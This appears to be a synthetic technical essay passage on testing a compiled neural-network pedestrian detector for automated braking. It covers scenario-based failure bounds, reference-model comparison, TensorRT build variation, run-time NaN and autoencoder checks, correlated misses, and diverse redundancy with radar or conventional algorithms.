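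The number of images can make such a test look stronger than it is. SMIRK's verification set has 208,884 images but only 1,888 simulated scenarios, or about 110 images per scenario. Images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a bound on the failure rate should be calculated from the number of scenarios. The test of the whole braking system had 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. If a tool bug affected one scenario in a hundred at random, a test with 25 scenarios would miss it 78% of the time.

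**Comparing implementations** doesn't require labelled images, so the team can use many hours of ordinary road footage. Radlak and colleagues call for back-to-back tests of this kind between the training model and the version that runs in the vehicle. The PyTorch model run in float64 on a CPU would be a good reference, because it avoids cuDNN and most rounding error.

The team should compare decisions as well as numerical outputs. Suppose the reference gives a confidence of 0.4485, the compiled model gives 0.4477, and the detection threshold lies between them. The difference of 0.0008 is within the 0.001 tolerance that Opera and OATest use, but only the reference reports a pedestrian. A few such changes in both directions could be harmless rounding. If nearly all of them remove pedestrian detections, the team should look for a bug.

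If the same faulty code resizes the camera image for both models, they will give the same wrong answer. *TorchLean* (2026) lists preprocessing mismatches, layout assumptions and compiler transformations among the common sources of failure, and notes that formal certification often does not cover the program that runs. It proposes using a single mathematical definition of the network for specification, execution and verification. A proof about that definition applies to the car only if the compiled kernels also follow it.

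**Restricting operators and shapes** rules out many bugs. A detector that never uses acosh or in-place operations avoids the bugs in them, unless the compiler introduces those operations itself. The input image has 752 × 480 × 3 = 1,082,880 values, about 1/2,000 of the number needed to overflow a signed 32-bit index. Even an intermediate tensor a hundred times as large wouldn't overflow it. But the detector needs convolution, so this restriction can't rule out convolution bugs, some of which appear in cuDNN's release notes.

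Keeping software versions fixed keeps the test results relevant, but fixing the compiler's version isn't enough. TensorRT chooses many kernels by timing them, so two builds of the same model with the same software can contain different kernels. The team should therefore install the compiled file it tested instead of rebuilding it. Radlak and colleagues expect vehicle models to need regular updates, and each update would produce a new file to test.

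**Run-time checks** monitor a system for problems after deployment. TrainCheck doesn't help here because it monitors training. SMIRK's safety check uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce familiar images and does badly on unfamiliar ones. The check applies the autoencoder to the area around each detected pedestrian and rejects the detection if the reproduction is poor.

This can stop the car from braking for a cone, but it can't restore a pedestrian detection that a compiler bug has removed, because there is nothing to examine. It also increased misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, while cutting false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23.

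Other run-time checks target these bugs more directly. When the car starts, it can run the model on a few saved images and compare the outputs with stored results, which would expose a fault that affects every image. It can also check each result for infinities and NaNs. If the compiled model uses float16, whose largest finite value is 65,504, an unusually bright scene could push an intermediate value to infinity and turn the confidence score into a NaN. A NaN is never greater than or equal to 0.448, so without the check the software would report no pedestrian.

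### Whether wide use and end-to-end testing are enough

A compiled detector with fixed shapes normally runs the same kernels in the same order for every image. If a bug depends on a tensor's shape, its memory layout or an operator's setting, it will affect either every test image or none. Many of the torch.compile bugs that Li and colleagues collected had such triggers. Wide use also provides some evidence that common operators such as convolution work correctly, particularly if other users run the same versions on the same hardware.

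Tool errors may also be a small part of the total risk. SMIRK's detector missed 3.4% of pedestrian images within 50 metres with the safety check on and still met its requirement. A bug that removed one pedestrian image in 100,000 would barely change that figure.

A car also gets several chances to detect each person. Hawkins's traffic-sign detector has to find a stop sign in only 95% of the images taken within 80 metres, because later software combines the results. If a detector had an independent 5% chance of missing an object in each image, its chance of missing the object in five images in a row would be about one in three million.

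The weak point is the word "independently". Without the safety check, SMIRK's detector missed 210 of 152,186 pedestrian images within 80 metres, or 0.138%. If these misses were independent, the share of five-image windows with at least two misses would be about

10 × 0.00138² ≈ 0.0019%

The actual share was 0.13%, about 70 times as high. These mistakes came from the model itself, not from tool errors, but a tool error that depends on the scene would cluster in the same way. If bright light causes an overflow, the overflow can last as long as the light does, so the next image can't be relied on to correct the error.

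Some bugs, such as races between GPU threads and the XLA bug at Anthropic, also depend on timing or on surrounding operations. Even with a fixed model and fixed shapes, tests may not reveal how these bugs behave on the road.

Which position is right depends mainly on the failure rate the application can tolerate. If one failure in 1,000 encounters is acceptable, for instance because a human driver is also watching, end-to-end tests of the final compiled model can provide most of the evidence. Testing can't realistically demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion. A tool's popularity can't supply the missing evidence, because nobody knows how many of its users would have noticed a rare wrong result.

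For such low rates, the system has to stay safe even when the detector is wrong. Radlak and colleagues' lane-keeping example pairs a neural network with the Canny edge detector, a conventional algorithm that needs no deep learning framework. A car could also use conventional radar processing to brake for an obstacle that the camera model misses. If the two systems failed independently, each in one encounter in 1,000, both would fail in one encounter in a million. A second neural network compiled with the same version of TensorRT would be much weaker protection, because one compiler bug could make both networks fail.
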